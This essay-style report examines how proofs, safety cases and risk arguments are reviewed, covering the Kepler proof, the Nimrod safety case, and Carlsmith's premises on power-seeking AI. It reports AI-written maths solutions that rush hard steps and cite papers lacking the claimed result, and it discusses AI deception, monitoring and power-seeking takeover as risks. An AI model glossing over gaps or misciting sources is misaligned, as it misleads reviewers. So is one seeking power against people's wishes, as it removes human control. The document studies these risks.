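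In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years. In 2003 the panel's leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They had checked many local claims, some of which took weeks, and found them all correct.

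The figure of 99% was thus a judgement based on a sample. Finding many hard steps correct is good evidence that the author is careful, but a step that nobody checked could still contain an error. Hales wanted more certainty, so he and 21 colleagues produced a formal proof with the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. They finished it in 2014, 11 years after he began the project.

In the First Proof tests, referees reviewed AI-generated mathematics without formal proofs. The organisers collected problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second round, the organisers brought 30 experts together for two days. Two or three of them reviewed each of 39 solutions from four AI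 systems, without knowing which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor revisions.

The referees noticed that the solutions often gave meticulous detail in routine parts and rushed through the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reviewer who picked lines at random would mostly see careful, correct work. In an argument network, "this follows from standard arguments" would be a separate node with no reason attached, so its reviewer could reject it. A citation would be an assumption, and its reviewer would have to check that the paper contains the result.

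The referees also had to decide which flaws were minor. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten, because some solutions were borderline. Lean rejects a proof with even a small gap until someone fills it. This can be a nuisance when the gap is harmless, but it prevents arguments about whether the gap is harmless.

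### From symbols to facts

Lean can prove something about a program or a machine only after someone has described it in symbols. The description may be wrong or incomplete, and the kernel can't detect this by checking the proof.

In 2005, researchers published a security proof for the exchange of messages that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the exchange by replaying one of its messages. This made a device install the same key again and reset its counters, so parts of the encrypted traffic became readable. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the mathematical model didn't cover when a device installs its key, so a reviewer who read only the proof would have found nothing wrong with it.

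Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in three systems for coordinating groups of computers, all with formal proofs of correctness. In 2017, they reported 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where proved code met ordinary code, for example where the proof relied on an assumption about how a file-reading routine would behave. The remaining errors were concentrated in a small number of assumptions, where people could look for them.

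The same problem affects proofs about AI systems. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that changing every pixel by less than a certain amount will never change the answer. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that broke such guarantees, because the proofs were based on exact arithmetic, while real computers round their numbers. An author can fix this by including rounding in the model, but the new proof then depends on the computer rounding as its manual describes.

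"This AI system will not deceive its users" is much harder to formalise, because nobody has a definition of deception to put into Lean. An author could choose a narrow definition, such as giving an answer that contradicts the system's own written reasoning, and might even prove that a system never does this. But people could still dispute that this is what deception means, or that the written reasoning reflects how the system reached its answer. Both claims would have to be added to the network as assumptions, which people would have to judge from experiments and experience.

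## Safety cases and risk reports reviewed premise by premise

Arguments about aircraft, reactors and AI systems depend on facts that no proof assistant can check. Engineers wrote such arguments, called safety cases, for outsiders to inspect long before anyone proposed argument networks. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

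Britain first required safety cases for nuclear sites, in 1965. It extended the requirement to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and burned in 1988, killing 167 people. Older regulations listed the specific precautions companies had to take, but they quickly went out of date and encouraged people to comply without thinking. A company that writes a safety case has to find the dangers itself and convince someone else that it has controlled them.

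### How engineers draw the argument

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which puts the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The table simplifies an example in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016).

| GSN element | Example | Nearest part of an argument network |
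|---|---|---|
| Goal | All identified hazards are eliminated or sufficiently reduced. | Main conclusion |
| Context | The identified hazards are H1 and H2. | Definition or assumption |
| Strategy | Argue about each hazard in turn. | Reason for a step |
| Subgoal | H1 has been eliminated. | Premise of that step |
| Subgoal | H2 has a probability below one in a million. | Premise of that step |
| Solution | Results of tests and analyses | Evidence for a premise |

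GSN doesn't require the steps to be valid. Test results can support the claim about H2, but tests alone would need about three million trials without a failure to give 95% confidence in a figure that low. Engineers usually combine tests with analysis, and a reviewer has to judge whether the combination is good enough.

The goal also covers only *identified* hazards. Concluding from it that the system is safe requires another premise, that the list of hazards is complete. Even experts find it hard to notice what is missing from a list, as the mechanics' fault-tree estimates showed.

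### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started when fuel reached a hot pipe in a compartment the crew couldn't get to. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before the accident, but several of its premises were false. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists them.

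| The safety case stated that | In fact |
|---|---|
| a fire detection and suppression system protected the area. | the area had neither. |
| the hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started. | it was routinely in use throughout the flight. |
| insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it. | the insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipe had none. |
| a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006. |

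These mistakes are in the premises, not the reasoning. If the compartment had contained a working fire suppression system, a fire there would have been less dangerous, so a reviewer who judged only whether the conclusion followed could have passed the step. A mechanic could have rejected the premise by looking inside the compartment with a torch. But nobody asked the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. Barstad would prefer reviewers who don't know the topic, which can work for checking steps but not for checking assumptions like these.

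The safety case also omitted a hazard, so reviewers had no claim about it to reject. A valve just ahead of the compartment could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and this fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep in through the joints. Crews had seen this happen on earlier flights, and it was probably the source of the fuel that burned.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, describes how three organisations handled the document. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot pipe, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, then rated the remaining hazards itself and called the pipe "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent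 adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

A program applying the weakest-link rule would have rejected the case when BAE handed it over, because so many nodes had no verdict. But once the project team had marked the pipe hazard "tolerable", the program would not have rejected the case because of that hazard, since the rule only combines verdicts and can't correct one that a reviewer gave without looking.

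All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that the handover took place in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with help from crews and mechanics, and call them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion.

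Haddon-Cave also warned that people found false comfort in the complexity of diagrams, having seen GSN charts that were yards long. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work he recommends, warns that a chart can make an argument look tidier than it is, for example by claiming that every hazard is under control and citing only a list of hazards as evidence. An argument network with thousands of nodes could impress people in the same way. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them to think.

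### Looking for reasons to doubt

Critics often complain that people who write safety cases look for support and not for problems. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a remedy: actively searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. "The compartment has no fire suppression system" would have been a defeater for the Nimrod's safety case, much as "Tweety is a penguin" is for the claim that Tweety flies. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe. This resembles Barstad's search for high-scoring networks on both sides, except that people judge whether the counter-case succeeds.

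The author has to answer each defeater by showing that it is wrong or by changing the system or the argument. If neither is possible, the doubt becomes a residual risk that whoever approves the system has to accept openly, so the safety case at least records what people were worried about.

Language models may help with the search. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested them on two safety cases for which people had already written defeaters, 103 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams and 20 for small drones. In a later project, models wrote 171 defeaters for the CERN system and for a car's adaptive cruise control, whose safety cases have 506 and 317 nodes. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), reviewers scored the parts of each defeater from 0 for absent to 2 for specific and reasonable. Such scores help remove vague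 objections, but the engineers may already have dealt with a sensible one.

The number of flaws reviewers miss is harder to measure. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found a significant number of fallacies. But this method counts only the flaws someone noticed. Comparing a model's defeaters with people's has the same limitation, because people's defeaters cover only the problems they thought of. To measure what reviewers miss, researchers would have to plant known errors, including false facts and missing hazards, in a realistic safety case and count how many the reviewers found.

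Conditions in practice are probably worse than in such a test. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers searching hundreds of pages to work out what the argument is, which the field calls "industrial archaeology". Authors also tend to assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers. Argument networks would remove the first problem by making the links explicit, but an author can leave necessary background out of a node as easily as out of a long document.

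### Formulas for confidence

Engineers have proposed many ways to turn judgements about evidence into one number for the whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway tested twelve of these methods by looking for an example in which each gave an implausible result, and they found one for nine of them. For two of the others, the original papers contained no worked example to build on, and for the third the example was unsuitable.

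One technique rates how well the evidence supports each claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence throughout, the main claim scored 0.801. They then supposed that the evidence about one hazard was bad, lowering the score for that claim from 0.8 to 0.05. The main claim's score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. If we read these scores as probabilities, the main claim should score at most 0.05, because it requires every hazard to be under control and so can't be more probable than the claim about any one of them.

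The technique's score also depends on how the author divides the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the hazards as one larger hazard, the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same. An author could raise the score by dividing the safe parts of the system into more pieces.

A different technique would have been little use on the Nimrod, because its result barely changes when hazards may be missing from the list. When confidence that the list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe dropped only from 90% to 86%.

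The evidence for these techniques was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the formula came within about one category of their answers on a five-point scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to tune the formula. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and none disagreed. The experts had seen a presentation about the technique but no data on its accuracy.

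These counterexamples don't count against probability theory. *Confidence Measures*, which presents a method connected with Assurance 2.0, adds up the doubts about the evidence to get the doubt about the main claim. Because the method adds doubts instead of averaging them, good evidence can't hide one bad piece. Assessors apply it only after they have judged the argument to be sound, and they use the results to find weak points and compare arguments, not to decide whether to approve a system. The figures still come from people's judgement, though, and the sum leaves out any hazard that the argument missed.

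### A safety case for an AI system

AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case and applied it to the most capable AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims in this literature by whether they assert safety directly, assert it only under certain constraints, or rely on what the system can do. The evidence for these claims includes tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and studies of how a model works inside.

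*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers in older industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. A developer who writes one after training a model has little chance to change the design. Kelly calls the usual result an "apologetic" safety case, in which the developer admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that is fine.

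*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about people misusing an AI system for cyberattacks. One branch ends in the claim that "incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The evidence for this claim has a defeater. The paper supposes that only a minor doubt remains, about how quickly the monitoring detects attacks rather than whether it can. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors then ignore this doubt when they weigh the evidence.

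That branch depends mostly on the words "all" and "novel". The developer's records can't support "all", because they don't include attacks that nobody detected. The developer could stage attacks to test the monitoring. Catching 299 out of 299 would give 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of attacks *like those*, but a novel attack may be unlike any that the testers thought of. The branch also needs the premise that a day is soon enough, which is false if an attacker can do the damage in an hour.

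Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough, based on the system and the risks of deploying it. A developer that sets this threshold after seeing the evidence can choose one that the evidence meets.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021, is an argument about a danger rather than for safety. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether AI systems that seek power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the product rule applies.

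The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They first worked alone, then questioned one another as a team, and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
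|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 25% |
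| 5. This ends in humanity permanently losing power. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the figures above** | **5%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The breakdown shows where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three premises together were about twice as likely as Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but they put the last three at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put them at 25%. The superforecasters were therefore more confident than Carlsmith that such AI systems were coming, though a reader who saw only the overall estimates might have thought they doubted it.

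Carlsmith points out that the sixth premise is partly a question of values. Someone could accept every prediction in the report and still reject the premise, so the superforecasters' good forecasting record is no reason to defer to them on it.

Other reviewers gave far higher estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well-reasoned, but put the risk above 77%. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for rough probabilities of loosely defined claims, so small differences between reviewers mean little, but the difference between 1% and 77% is too large to be explained by imprecise estimates.

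### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares and others object that long lists of premises make the product of their probabilities too low, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment asked about this directly in its survey and described three ways it can happen. People may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the next one. They may overlook that the premises tend to be true together. Or they may avoid probabilities close to 100%, even when the evidence supports them.

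For example, suppose someone gives 80% to anything that sounds likely. If six likely things must all happen for catastrophe to occur, they will put its probability at 0.8^6, or 26%. But if six likely things must all go right to avoid catastrophe, they will put the probability of avoiding it at 26%, and so the probability of catastrophe at 74%. Soares thinks the second framing is closer to the truth, because survival requires many things to go right.

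The reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities introduces no error in itself, so the objection is about how people estimate them. Errors in those estimates can make the product too high or too low, and someone who is overconfident about every premise will get one that is too high. Estimating the probability of the conclusion directly can also mislead, since psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so a low figure doesn't show that the other routes are unlikely.

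One test is to ask people directly for the probability of the conclusion and compare it with the product of the premise probabilities. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product, but that gap alone doesn't establish the objection, because the figures are medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median of people's individual products. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first says 20% and 80%, the second 80% and 20%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, which gives a product of 4%. Multiplying each person's own figures gives 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%, which is four times as high even though all three people are consistent. A proper test would compare each forecaster's direct estimate with that forecaster's own product.

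The reviewers can also argue for the opposite conclusion, by listing what has to go right and multiplying those probabilities. If the two results add up to much more or less than 100%, at least some of the estimates are wrong. This applies Barstad's test for contradictions to probabilities instead of verdicts.

### After the forecasts

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. A year later, he moved it only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. Both sets of figures predate more recent AI systems, so they are now more useful as a record of how people reviewed the argument than as forecasts.

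A reviewer's verdict on one version of a premise doesn't automatically apply to another, because the answer can depend heavily on wording. On a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but they gave 80% to Carlsmith's first premise, which also concerns very capable AI. Carlsmith says the two answers are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he doubts that the difference justifies so large a gap. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the evidence for an argument like Carlsmith's, using claims that are closely related to his six premises but not identical.

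*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that brought together people worried about AI risk and sceptics. To settle their doubts, the worried group would look mainly to progress in alignment research, and the sceptics to lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Answering one group's questions would often not have persuaded the other. The groups disagreed more about the near future than about the long run, so part of the dispute was about timing. A list of premises can show people where they disagree, but it may not show what evidence would change their minds.

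### What the records can show

The best way to test these reviews would be to compare them with what happened afterwards. Graydon and Holloway suggest collecting old safety cases and checking whether systems with higher confidence scores had fewer accidents. If not, the scores weren't measuring confidence in safety. This comparison would be hard to make because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

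False acceptances can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose every wrongly approved system has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. After ten years, about 90% of them will have had none, and their safety cases will look fine. The Nimrod's hot pipe dated from about 1969, decades before the 2006 crash. False rejections are even harder to find, because a system that never enters service has no service record that could show the rejection was a mistake.

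Accident reports give a skewed picture because investigators study failed safety cases far more closely than successful ones, and they know which part to look at. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called such accidents rare opportunities to learn. His inquiry shows convincingly how one review failed, but it can't show how often reviews fail or whether the aircraft would have been safer without a safety case.

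Records are more useful for checking individual premises than for checking a conclusion, because people can check a premise before the conclusion fails. Before the Nimrod accident, maintenance records already showed about 30 fuel coupling leaks a year, which was more than one per million flying hours. A hot-air duct on another Nimrod had also ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared. If each premise had been a separate node with the relevant records attached, and someone had asked a mechanic to check the safety case's leak rate, the mechanic could have rejected it in a few minutes.
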